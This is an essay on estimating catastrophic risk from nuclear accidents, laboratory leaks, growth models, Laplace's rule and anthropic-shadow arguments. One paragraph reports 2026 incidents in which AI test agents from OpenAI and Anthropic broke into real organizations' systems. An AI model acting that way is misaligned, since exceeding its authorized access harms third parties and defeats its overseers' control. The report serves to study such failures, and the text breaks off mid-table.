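On January 21, 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule Air Base in Greenland. The conventional explosives in the bombs detonated and scattered plutonium over the ice. The aircraft was on airborne alert, a program that kept armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Two years earlier, another B-52 with four hydrogen bombs had collided with its tanker over Palomares, Spain. The United States stopped the alert flights immediately after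 the Thule crash.

The dates of the accidents are encouraging. Nineteen happened in the 1950s and twelve from 1960 to 1968, but only one from 1969 to 1980, when the country still had more than 20,000 warheads. The rate fell by a factor of 16 between the last two periods, from about 1.3 accidents a year to one in twelve years.

Better equipment explains part of this. From 1962 the United States fitted some of its weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without the code from arming the weapon. In 1968 the Defense Department began requiring the chance of a nuclear explosion in a crash or fire to be below one in a million per accident. Designers later added "strong links", which block the firing signal unless it is exactly right, and "weak links", which fail early in a fire and leave the weapon inert. But much of the improvement probably came from flying fewer armed bombers.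 Missiles on land and in submarines had taken over much of the bombers' job, so the air force could give up the alert flights without losing much.

The list of 32 accidents cannot confirm the one-in-a-million standard. Even if each accident had carried a 2 percent chance of a nuclear explosion, there would have been about a 52 percent chance of no explosions.

Accidents continued after the United States had gained experience with nuclear weapons. In 1980, a technician in Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a socket down a missile silo, and it pierced a fuel tank. The missile exploded hours later, killing one man and throwing its warhead out of the silo. In August 2007, 62 years after Hiroshima, an air force crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing that the warheads were on board. The warheads were missing for about a day and a half before anyone noticed.

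### Laboratories and the problem of secrecy

In April 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet biological weapons program had about fifty years of experience by then. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Boris Yeltsin admitted only in 1992 that the military was responsible. The cover-up kept other laboratories from learning much from the accident.

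The origin of the 1977 influenza pandemic is less clear. An H1N1 virus appeared in China and the Soviet Union that year and spread around the world, mainly among people under about 26. H1N1 had been absent from humans since 1957, yet the new virus was nearly identical to strains from around 1950. Influenza viruses mutate as they circulate, so this one had probably been kept frozen since then. Some scientists suspect that it escaped from a laboratory. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall, in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015), considered a failed vaccine trial more likely. Better containment would prevent a laboratory escape but not a vaccine accident, which calls for better checks on what doctors inject.

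Most of the known accidents happened to experienced holders, as did the false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 reviewed in Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2013), which all occurred in the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia. But the two oldest nuclear states have owned the great majority of the world's warheads, so they have had the most opportunities for accidents, and outsiders know far more about American accidents than about Pakistani or North Korean ones. The record therefore doesn't show that novices are safer. Newer holders have had accidents too. In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan.

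The record shows that experience is not enough to bring P close to zero, but it does not show whether new holders have a higher P than old ones. The best evidence for learning comes from comparing a single holder with its own past, and the American list appears to show improvement over time.

Accidents in 2026 raise the same issue for AI. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes the events. *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic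 says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are among the most experienced AI developers in the world, and both were running tests, so keeping the models from inexperienced or malicious users would not have prevented these breaches. However, each new model can do things that earlier ones could not, so even an experienced developer is partly a novice with its latest model.

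### Who pays for safety?

Some people argue that dangerous technologies tend to become safer or fall out of use, because the more unsafe a technology is, the less people want to use it. If flying were too dangerous, people would stop flying, and airlines would have to make their aircraft safer to win them back. On this view, a technology makes the world much worse through accidents only if most of the harm falls on people who don't use it.

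Pathogens fit that description. Suppose a laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost the world $10 billion, an expected loss of $1 million a year. A safety system that costs $100,000 a year would halve the risk, saving the world an expected $500,000 a year. But if the laboratory would bear only 1 percent of the damage, the system would save it only $5,000 a year, and a laboratory that considers only its own costs would not buy it.

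Competition also weakens the incentive to prevent accidents. American commanders knew that flying hydrogen bombs around the clock risked accidents, but accepted the risk because they feared losing their bombers to a surprise attack. When one of these bombers crashed near Thule, plutonium fell on Greenland, which belonged to Denmark, whose declared policy banned nuclear weapons from its territory. The Danes had a strong interest in safer bombers but couldn't build them.

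Defenders of the argument can reply that the United States did find a safer way to deter an attack, and that engineers tend to remove such side effects over time. Thule is a fair example, but the United States could learn from that accident because it survived it. Engineering also cannot entirely remove the conflict between keeping nuclear weapons ready to launch within minutes and having enough time to discover a mistake.

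### Richer and safer?

Even if individual holders spend too little on safety, a whole society might spend more as it grows richer. Leopold Aschenbrenner modeled this idea in an economics paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk and growth* (2019). In his model, the risk of an existential catastrophe rises and then falls, an inverted U that economists call a Kuznets curve. We may now be in a "time of perils", able to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it.

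Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the model. Let A be the level of technology and x the share of its possible output that society consumes, giving up the rest for safety. Then

hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β

with α greater than zero, so that better technology is more dangerous if nothing else changes. They also assume that β is greater than α. This means that a society could hold its consumption steady, put all further growth into safety, and watch the risk fall.

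A planner chooses x to maximize expected welfare. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, so the planner sets x at 1 and risk rises with technology. Once people are rich, another car or holiday adds little, but a catastrophe would destroy a very pleasant life, so the planner gives up more and more consumption for safety.

In this model, whether humanity can survive indefinitely depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, the hazard rate eventually falls exponentially, the cumulative hazard H stays finite, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is positive. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. That is too slow to keep H finite, so a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. If γ is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a positive constant, which also makes an eventual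 catastrophe certain.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate of γ from the economic literature. In their simulation, which starts in 1949, the hazard rate is set at 0.1 percent a year today and begins to fall around 2049. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65 percent. They chose some of the parameters to make the curve easy to see, so neither the date nor the survival chance is a forecast, but the simulation still illustrates how the risk is spread over time. A 65 percent chance of survival means a cumulative hazard, H, of about 0.43, and only about 0.03 of that comes before the peak. More than nine-tenths of the risk in the simulation comes after the peak because the hazard rate falls so slowly.

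The philosopher David Thorstad criticized the earlier version. According to *Summary*, an outline of his paper *High risk, low reward*, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils but objects that the model made consumption the source of the risk, when the worst risks plausibly come from technology. In the 2024 version, technology raises the hazard rate directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers him. It does answer that objection, but the model still has a single planner who sets x well for everyone, whereas in a world of many holders each sets its own.

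The model also implies, surprisingly, that faster progress can improve the chance of survival. If risk comes from being in a dangerous state, faster progress means less time in that state. In the simulation, jumping ahead by ten years raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) states in the abstract of a newer version that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high, provided that some risky technology already exists. This seems to contradict Waltz, who was glad that nuclear weapons spread slowly.

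The contradiction disappears if handling improves with time and faster progress does not speed up that improvement. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of this, which can also be stated in terms of E and P. Suppose P falls as 1/(1 + t)², where t is time in years. If E grows as (1 + t)^0.5, a risk that starts at 1 percent a year adds up to an H of only 0.02 over all future time. If E instead grows as (1 + t)^1.5, H grows without limit and catastrophe is certain. Handling improves at the same rate in both cases, and only the faster spread of the technology makes catastrophe certain in the second.

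### The dangerous decade

Justin Shovelain and Alexey Turchin expect something closer to the second case. *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe* (2018) starts from Sotos's formula for many holders but drops his assumption that their number is constant. Shovelain and Turchin argue that as equipment gets cheaper, the number of holders grows exponentially, perhaps doubling every two years, and each holder's technology also becomes more dangerous. The paper is an unfinished draft that still contains questions about its formulas, but its main result is easy to check.

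If 100 holders each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the total risk is about 0.1 percent a year. At that rate, the chance that a catastrophe has occurred reaches 50 percent after about 690 years. If the number of holders doubles every two years, that takes only about 16 years. The chance then rises from 10 percent to 90 percent in roughly nine years, which is why Shovelain and Turchin speak of a "dangerous decade".

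The model is much less sensitive to P than Sotos's. Dividing P by ten makes the median survival time ten times longer in Sotos's model, but adds less than seven years here if the number of holders doubles every two years. If better handling reduced P by a factor of 16, as much as the rate of American weapon accidents fell after 1968, four doublings would cancel the gain in eight years. To keep the overall risk from rising, handling would have to improve as fast as the technology spreads.

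Shovelain and Turchin describe one natural brake. Smaller catastrophes are more likely than large ones and may come first, and a bad enough one could halt technological progress before anyone can cause a worse one. But if the number of holders grows too quickly, several smaller catastrophes could happen together and add up to a global one. The accident at Thule, which the world could survive, acted as a milder brake by leading the United States to change its practice.

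The assumed doubling of E is the weakest part of the argument. Shovelain and Turchin support it with the falling price of computing and of reading DNA, but a person who can afford to read DNA cannot necessarily build a pathogen, and most of the novices in the 2026 laboratory trial failed at easier tasks. E also cannot exceed the number of people alive, but that limit would come too late to prevent the dangerous decade. Starting from 100 holders, E would take about fifty years of doubling to reach the limit, and on these assumptions the dangerous decade would be over within twenty years.

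## What do eighty years without nuclear war show by themselves?

Any model in which risk changes over time needs a starting value, and for nuclear war the obvious source is the historical record. No state fought with nuclear weapons in any of the 80 years from 1946 through 2025. If we ignore all other evidence, such as Cuba, Thule and the size of the arsenals, and score each year only as war (1) or no war (0), the record is a row of 80 zeros. These data can rule out high risks but can barely distinguish between low ones.

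### Eighty zeros

In the constant-hazard model, with a yearly risk of p, the chance of 80 clear years is (1 - p)^80.

| Fixed yearly risk | Chance of 80 years without a nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 5% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

If the risk of nuclear war were 10 percent a year, the chance of eighty years without one would be about 1 in 4,600, so anyone who believed that figure in 1946 should have abandoned it long ago. A risk of 5 percent a year also looks doubtful. But the record favors 0.1 percent over 1 percent only by a factor of two, which is as much evidence as one toss of heads gives that a coin is two-headed rather than fair. It favors 0.01 percent over 0.1 percent by a factor of only 1.07. It would take about 330 years without nuclear war to favor 0.1 percent over 1 percent by a factor of 20.

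Statisticians often summarize a record without events by an upper bound on the yearly probability of an event, p. They choose the value of p at which eighty years without an event would have had only a 5 percent chance. Solving (1 - p)^80 = 0.05 gives about 3.7 percent a year. Dividing 3 by the number of years gives nearly the same result, 3.75 percent, because exp(-3) is about 0.05.

This "95 percent upper bound" means that any annual risk above 3.7 percent would have given less than a 5 percent chance of 80 years without nuclear war. It does not mean that there is a 95 percent chance that the true risk is below 3.7 percent. There is no lower bound, because a risk of zero fits the record perfectly. Hellman's 1 percent and Bunn's 1 in 1,000 are both well below 3.7 percent, so the bound gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

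### Laplace's rule of succession

Forecasting from the record also requires a *prior*, a statement of how likely each possible rate was before anyone saw the record. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used the simplest one, the uniform prior, which makes every rate between 0 and 100 percent equally likely. His rule of succession follows from this prior, and a game with balls gives the same answer without calculus.

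Suppose we throw a ball onto a line one meter long, and it is equally likely to land anywhere on it. Its distance from the left end represents the unknown yearly risk of nuclear war, so a ball at 3 centimeters means 3 percent. We then throw another ball in the same way for each year. If that ball lands to the left of the first one, there is a war that year. With the first ball at 3 centimeters, this happens 3 percent of the time.

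After eighty years without a war, the first ball is still the leftmost of 81. The next year has a war only if its ball lands to the left of all of them. Each of the 82 balls is equally likely to be the leftmost, and the order of the first 81 doesn't affect the chance that the new one is. The chance of war in the next year is therefore 1/82, or about 1.2 percent.

For the following century, throw 100 more balls, which makes 181. There is at least one war if the leftmost of the 181 is among the 100 new ones, and the chance of that is 100/181, or about 55 percent. In general, after n clear years the chance of at least one war in the next m years is

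m / (n + m + 1)

A known, fixed risk of 1/82 a year would give a higher figure for the century, about 71 percent. The earlier figure is lower because it treats the yearly rate as unknown, so each year without catastrophe lowers the estimate, to 1/83 after one more year and 1/102 after twenty. This is called an *exchangeable model* because the order of the years does not matter. It assumes, but does not show, that the true rate is the same every year, whereas in the models of improving handling the danger itself declined.

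RobertHarling (2020), in *A toy model for technological existential risk*, applied Laplace's rule to the invention of dangerous technologies and noticed that the size of the unit hardly affected the answer, though he had not worked out why. Counting 8 clear decades instead of 80 clear years gives a chance of 10/19, or 53 percent, for the next ten decades. Counting in months gives 56 percent. The results are close because changing the unit multiplies n and m in the formula by the same number, so only the extra 1 in the denominator makes a small difference.

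The starting date can matter much more. Counting from 1945 instead of 1946 gives one year with nuclear war in 81. Laplace's rule then puts the probability of nuclear war at 2/83, or 2.4 percent, for the following year and about 80 percent for the following century, up from 55 percent. The reason for leaving out 1945 is that Japan could not retaliate in kind, which we know from the history of the war and not from the yearly count.

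### The prior decides

The main argument for the uniform prior is that it treats all rates alike, so nobody can accuse the person using it of having built in the answer. But what counts as treating them alike depends on the scale. Someone who considers every *yearly* risk equally likely must believe, before seeing any data, that the chance of war is 1/2 in the first year and 100/101 in the first century. That would have been a bizarre opinion to hold in January 1946, and it still has some influence on the estimate after 80 years of data.

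The British statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that avoids the dependence on scale, so two people get the same forecasts whether they describe the unknown as a probability, as odds or in some other equivalent way. Its density is proportional to 1/√(p(1 - p)), which puts more weight near 0 and near 100 percent. About 6 percent of the weight is on yearly risks below 1 percent, compared with 1 percent under the uniform prior. After 80 years without nuclear war, it gives a probability of 0.5/81, or about 0.6 percent, for war in the following year, and about 33 percent for the following century. It still puts the chance of war in the first year at 50 percent, so it isn't a realistic estimate of the risk in 1946 either.

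Both priors treat a yearly risk of 1 to 2 percent as no likelier, or not much likelier, than one of 51 to 52 percent. People who argue about nuclear risk usually disagree about the order of magnitude, so one might instead give equal weight to each factor of ten. If the yearly risk is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10, this gives about 12 percent for the century. The weakness of this prior is that it requires choosing a lower limit, and an 80-year record cannot show which limit is right. Lowering it to 1 in a billion cuts the figure to about 5 percent.

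Another prior puts half the weight on "no risk at all" and spreads the other half uniformly. Eighty clear years are certain if there is no risk, but had a 1/81 chance under the uniform prior, since the first ball had to be the leftmost of 81. The record therefore favors "no risk" by 81 to 1, and the probability that there is any risk falls to 1/82. Multiplying this by the 55 percent from Laplace's rule gives about a 0.7 percent chance of nuclear war in the following century.

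| Prior | Chance of war in the following year | Chance of war in the following century |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (Laplace) | 1.2% | 55% |
| Jeffreys | 0.6% | 33% |
| Equal weight to each factor of ten, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 | 0.2% | 12% |
| Half on "no risk", half uniform | 0.015% | 0.7% |

The last figure in the table is about one-eightieth of the first, though every row uses the same 80 years without nuclear war. A much smaller weight on "no risk" would also have a large effect. A 10 percent weight gives a 5.5 percent chance of nuclear war over a century, and a 1 percent weight gives a 30 percent chance.

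The forecaster Nuño Sempere gave a reason to consider "no risk" in a comment on RobertHarling's post. Laplace's rule implies that even an event that has never happened will eventually happen, because m/(n + m + 1) approaches 1 as m grows. Sempere would rather leave some chance that no technology of the kind in question exists, so that a long record without the event should bring the estimate close to zero. He added that in his experience the rule tends to give probabilities that are too high.

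He is right about the mathematics. The uniform prior gives no weight to a risk of exactly zero, so no record can ever lead to that conclusion, and the same is true of Jeffreys's prior. But the probability of a nuclear war approaches certainty slowly. Starting from 80 clear years, Laplace's rule gives a 50 percent chance of war within the next 81 years, 90 percent within 729 and 99 percent within about 8,000. For anyone planning for this century, the objection that the rule begins with absurdly high risks seems more serious than the one that it ends in certainty.

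The claim that a risk is exactly zero is much easier to defend for a technology that may not exist than for nuclear war. Nine states have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to see what could make the chance of war exactly zero. For human extinction through nuclear war, it is more reasonable to give some probability to the risk being zero, since Scouras found no credible way for such a war to cause extinction.

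The 0.7 percent also depends heavily on comparing "no risk" with an alternative that fits the record poorly. The record favors "no risk" by 81 to 1 because the alternative spread nearly all of its weight over risks above 1 percent a year, many of them far above. If the alternative is instead a fixed risk of 1 percent a year, the record favors "no risk" by only about 2.2 to 1, and the chance of war in the following century is about 20 percent.

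Laplace's rule also gives the same probability to every event that has not happened over the same period. Since 1946 there has been no use of a nuclear weapon in war, no large nuclear war and no human extinction, so the rule gives each a 55 percent chance in the following century. But a large nuclear war must be less likely than the use of even one weapon, unless every use leads to a large war. The rule would give the same 55 percent chance to an invasion from Mars. Nobody believes that, because we have other information about Mars, and we have plenty of other information about nuclear war too.

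### A catastrophe that leaves nobody to count it

The count so far assumes that if there had been a war, someone would be alive to record it. Sempere raised this problem in the same comment. If a catastrophe kills everyone, nobody is left to revise an estimate. This is called *observation selection*, meaning that only histories with survivors contain anyone to study the record.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, examined disasters that would destroy the Earth or permanently sterilize it, such as a collapse of the vacuum that spreads through space at the speed of light. They argue that the survival of life on Earth for almost four billion years gives a "false sense of security" about how rare such disasters are. Observers can only find themselves on planets that have not yet been destroyed, so they would see a long past without such disasters however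 common they were. On this argument, a typical region of space might be sterilized every 10,000 years, and the Earth might just have been extremely lucky.

Tegmark and Bostrom get around the problem by using the date of the Earth's formation. If sterilizing disasters were frequent, few regions would last long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this date with estimates of when habitable planets formed and concluded that such disasters strike a given planet at most about once in a billion years. They expressly exclude disasters that only technology makes possible, and give nuclear annihilation as an example.

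Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the worry to disasters that people might survive. Suppose a gigantic volcanic eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in some period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Out of 200 such histories, 100 have no eruption. The other 100 have one, and people survive in 10 of them. Observers therefore exist in 110 histories, and only 10 of these, or 1 in 11, include an eruption. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times its frequency in the histories with observers.

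This factor grows as the event gets deadlier, and it is infinite for an event that nobody survives. Ćirković and colleagues infer that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to extinguish humanity. The hidden part of the record, which they call the *anthropic shadow*, covers catastrophes so severe and recent that nobody would be here if they had happened. For example, geologists could never find the crater of a 100-kilometer asteroid that struck within the last million years.

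Their paper is mainly about natural disasters, but the same arithmetic applies to nuclear war. If the risk of nuclear war were 5 percent a year, about 165 of 10,000 histories beginning in 1946 would reach the end of 2025 without one.

- If every history with a war leaves observers, 1.7 percent of the histories with observers have a clear record.
- If a tenth of them do, the 165 clear histories are among about 1,149 with observers, which is 14 percent.
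- If none of them do, every history with observers has a clear record.

If a nuclear war would leave no one alive, anyone looking back over the past eighty years is certain to find no nuclear war, whether the risk was 0.1 percent a year or 50 percent. Someone who thinks the world has merely been lucky could then seemingly dismiss the whole record as evidence.

### Survival is evidence too

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that this conclusion is a mistake. He accepts that survivors tend to have unusually quiet pasts, but points out that the existence of survivors is also evidence, because people are more likely to survive for a long time if the risk is low. He argues that the two effects cancel, which leaves the ordinary estimate unchanged.

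If a tenth of the possible histories with a nuclear war leave observers, then observers exist at the end of 2025 in about 11 percent of all histories when the annual risk of war is 5 percent, and in about 93 percent when it is 0.1 percent. The existence of observers therefore favors the lower risk by a factor of 8.1. Among the histories with observers, 14 percent have had no nuclear war at the higher risk, compared with 99 percent at the lower one, which favors the lower risk by a further factor of 6.9.

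Multiplying 8.1 by 6.9 gives 56, the same as the plain count (92 percent divided by 1.65 percent). If no observers remain in any history with a war, the content of the record adds no further evidence, but the existence of observers then favors the lower risk by the full factor of 56. Deadlier wars therefore shift evidence from the content of the record to the existence of observers without reducing the total.

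The same reasoning deals with the factor of 5.5. If the chance of an eruption is 1/2 per period, survivors will find eruptions in about 1 in 11 periods. But finding eruptions at that rate doesn't mean they should believe the chance is 1/2, because one eruption in 11 periods is about 72 times as likely if the chance is 1/11 as if it is 1/2. The deadliness of eruptions cancels out of this comparison. Thomas compares the error to base-rate neglect, as when a doctor trusts a negative test and forgets how likely the patient was to have the disease before the test.

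Survival can count as evidence even though nobody could have observed anything else. Thomas traces the feeling that it cannot to a familiar example. A woman fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. Since her net could not have caught a smaller one, she learns nothing about small fish from the catch. But suppose she knows that the maker designed the net to catch every fish in that pond. Then the size of the holes is good evidence that there are no small fish, although she still could not have caught one. What her evidence supports does not depend on whether it could have been different.

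He also imagines Jill, who lives on Mars and studies the Earth. A disaster on Earth would not have killed her, so she can use the Earth's survival as evidence in the ordinary way. Jack, on Earth, knows everything she knows about the history of both planets. The only difference is that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill", and neither fact seems to favor a high or a low rate of disaster. If Jill ought to conclude that the rate is low, so ought Jack.

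*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar conclusion using a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive, then have to play again and may switch guns. Your survival is evidence that you picked the safer gun, so you should keep it. A player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has about a 1 in 1,000 chance. A commenter, Jonas Moss, at first defended the view that the survivor learns nothing.

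The disagreement affects some practical arguments. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued in 1983 that particle accelerators would not trigger a collapse of the vacuum, since natural cosmic rays have been producing more violent collisions for billions of years. Ćirković and colleagues answer that this record should not reassure us, because no one would be alive to observe a world where a collapse had happened. If Thomas is right, the argument from survival is sound. He calculates that the plain method gives a slightly stronger result than Tegmark and Bostrom's. At the 95 percent level, it limits the rate to at most one collapse in 4.5 billion years, compared with one in 2.5 billion under their method.

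Some philosophers reject a premise of Thomas's argument, that people should set their expectations by the known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. If a coin toss decides whether there will be few people or many, he still gives heads a probability of one half for somebody who knows who she is and when she lives. *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas, 2021) defends a general principle of this kind. He concedes that critics are likely to object to it, though rejecting it would make ordinary reasoning about coins depend on how many people each toss might eventually produce.

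### Many worlds

The anthropic shadow is easier to defend if many worlds like ours really exist. Thomas himself gives an example that helps explain why. Someone looks for ten people who have reached 100 on a Mediterranean diet, and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because he would probably have found ten such people even if the diet were unhealthy. If he had instead chosen ten people at random in their youth and all of them had reached 100, it would be excellent evidence. If ours is the only world, its survival is like that of the people chosen at random. But if there are a vast number of worlds, some would survive at almost any level of risk, so the existence of survivors somewhere would show very little.

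In *Nuclear Fine-Tuning and the Illusion of Teleology*, Reed applies this idea to nuclear war. The laws of physics seem finely adjusted to permit life, which some people take as a sign of God. A common reply is that there may be many universes, and living things naturally find themselves in one that permits life. Reed argues that anyone who accepts this reply should also accept that people naturally find themselves in a world without a nuclear war in its past, whether or not deterrence is stable.

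*Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, the version of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with two volcanic islands. A recent eruption has reduced one island's population to 10, while the other still has 20 people. Only a third of the people live on an island that has had an eruption, even though half the islands have had one. Similarly, if half of all worlds have had a nuclear war that killed 95 percent of their population, about 95 percent of the people alive today live in worlds that have not had one.

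Reed is more than 95 percent confident that the reply about many universes works for nuclear war if it works for God, but only about 60 percent confident that there really are many worlds with nuclear deterrence, most of which have had a catastrophe. The argument needs these worlds to exist, because merely possible ones contain nobody and so cannot supply the extra observers.

According to *Against Anthropic Shadow*, the effect requires not only many worlds but also a particular view of which observers one should compare oneself with. Suppose that nobody survives a nuclear war and that there are countless worlds with equal populations. If you regard yourself as a random pick from everyone alive in 2025, you were certain to find a clear record, so that record does not favor a low risk at all. If you regard yourself as a random pick from everyone alive between 1946 and 2025, finding yourself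 as late as 2025 is evidence about the risk. At a risk of 5 percent a year, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the person-years in that period fall in 2025, compared with 12 in 1,000 at a risk of 0.1 percent. The clear record then favors the lower risk by a factor of about 14.

So the factor is 1, 14 or 56, depending on whether many worlds exist and who counts as a fellow observer. There is no agreed way to decide who counts, and it is unclear what "alive in 2025" would mean on a planet with a different history. It seems unwise to discard 80 years of evidence on this basis.

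### A war that people survive

A simpler reason to doubt that the shadow hides much of the nuclear record is that the shadow is strong only if a war leaves almost nobody alive, and people would probably survive a nuclear war. A war between India and Pakistan could kill tens of millions of people and still leave most of the world's population alive to record it. Even after a large war between Russia and the United States, survivors in the southern hemisphere would know what had happened.

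Reed assumes that many worlds exist and counts people instead of histories. On that approach, if the risk of nuclear war is 5 percent a year and war leaves half the population alive, only about 3 percent of people in 2025 would live in a history without nuclear war. That is close to the 1.7 percent of histories that would have no such war. If war leaves only 5 percent alive, as Reed supposes, the share of people rises to about 25 percent, and a record like ours would no longer be very surprising.

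But a clear record would still be very surprising if the risk were 10 percent a year. Almost every world would have had a nuclear war by now, and the few survivors in each would together far outnumber the people in worlds without one. Only about 0.4 percent of people would find a clear record, so even on Reed's assumptions, 80 years without nuclear war favor an annual risk of 0.1 percent over one of 10 percent by a factor of about 230.

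One reader of the forum post objected that only people able to study the record should count. Nuclear war would destroy cities with universities in particular, so the number of such people might fall by much more than the population, which would strengthen the shadow somewhat. Reed was skeptical that only they should count, and people outside universities can also notice that there has been a nuclear war.

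### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

The same statistics give much stronger results when the record is long. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. They assumed a constant extinction rate, compared high rates with a negligible one, and rejected the rates that made surviving that long too unlikely.

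A yearly risk of natural extinction above 1 in 87,000 would have given humanity less than a 10 percent chance of lasting this long. A yearly risk above 1 in 14,000 would have made that chance less than one in a million. If the record begins with the first members of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the 10 percent threshold falls from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 870,000.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much observation selection could affect their bounds. Our ancestors may have needed a long time to develop language, writing and science, in which case any scientist would find a long human past. The researchers modeled this in four ways. When the decisive step could happen by chance at any time, the bounds changed by less than a factor of two, however slow the step was on average. This is because, if extinction usually came quickly, any species that produced scientists before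 dying out would usually have done so quickly too. For example, if extinctions came every 1,000 years on average and the step usually took a million, those scientists would typically find a past of only about 1,000 years.

The bias becomes severe only if science takes close to 200,000 years to develop, with almost no chance of arriving earlier. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. Some communities in Africa had art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Other species, such as *Homo erectus*, which lasted more than 1.7 million years, also provide a check that does not depend on our own survival.

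Thomas objects that even the fixed-time model should produce no bias. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take it as given that humans survived long enough to become scientists, and ask only what the remaining evidence adds. If survival to that point also counts as evidence, all four models give the same bounds as the simple calculation. Thomas and Snyder-Beattie's group disagree about the theory but agree that the bounds on natural extinction are sound.

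These bounds don't show that nuclear weapons are safe, because they apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined over human history, and nuclear weapons have existed for only about eighty of those 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare the bounds with the risk from the Cuban crisis, when President Kennedy put the odds of war at "between one out of three and even". If only one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes.

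Eighty years without nuclear war is a record 2,500 times shorter than humanity's 200,000 years of survival, so it sets a proportionally weaker limit on the risk. Those 200,000 years exclude a natural extinction risk above 1 in 14,000 a year, because a higher risk would have given humanity less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long. By the same standard, the nuclear record excludes only a risk of war above about 16 percent a year.

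## Does one fixed risk per year fit the record?

Laplace's rule assumes that the risk of nuclear war was the same in 1950, 1962 and 2025. Many people who expect a catastrophe also assume a fixed yearly risk, and they argue that however small it is, a catastrophe becomes nearly certain in time. But eighty years without nuclear war are equally compatible with a fixed risk and with one that has risen or fallen a great deal. If the risk keeps falling fast enough, the catastrophe may never happen.

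### A half-life for civilization

The physicist David Gross, who shared the Nobel Prize in 2004, made the argument several times in 2026. In July he put the risk of nuclear war at about 2 percent a year and concluded that "the half-life of civilization is 34 years", according to a statement by the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings (2026). Physicists use the same calculation for radioactive decay. If the risk is fixed at 2 percent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for 34 years is 0.98^34, or about 50 percent.

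In an interview by Ghose, *The chances of you living 50 years are very small*, Gross called the 2 percent figure "not a rigorous estimate", but said that the chance of living another 50 years was very small and the chance of living 200 was infinitesimal. At 2 percent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for 50 years is 36 percent, which few people would call very small. It falls to 13 percent for 100 years and 1.8 percent for 200. He also described 35 years as the "expected lifetime", but that is roughly the median. The average wait is 50 years, which is longer than the median because a few waits would last for centuries.

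In a March lecture, Gross spoke of the half-life of "humanity". Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war* explained this as a 50 percent chance that our species will be extinct in a little over three decades. That would follow only if every nuclear war killed everyone.

Gross says the risk was about 1 percent a year at the end of the twentieth century and has doubled since, because arms control treaties have lapsed and a new arms race has begun. His half-life assumes that the risk will stay constant for the next 34 years, even though by his account it doubled in the last thirty or so.

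### What a clear record can identify

Suppose several nuclear wars had happened since 1946. To measure how well a possible path of risk over time fits that history, a statistician would multiply the hazard rates at the times the wars began, then multiply the result by exp(-H), where H is the cumulative hazard over the whole period. Of two paths with the same H, the one with higher rates when the wars began would fit better, so the dates of the wars would help show how the risk had changed.

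With no nuclear wars in the record, there are no war dates to use, and the probability of the record is just exp(-H). That probability depends on the total risk, H, and not on when the risk occurred, so every path with the same H fits the record equally well. The four paths below all have an H of 0.8 from 1946 through 2025, so each gives a 45 percent chance of 80 years without a nuclear war.

| Yearly risk from 1946 through 2025 | Risk in 2026 | Chance of war in the following century if the pattern continues |
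|---|---|---|
| 1% throughout | 1% | 63% |
| Starts at 3.3% and falls by 4% a year | 0.13% | 3% |
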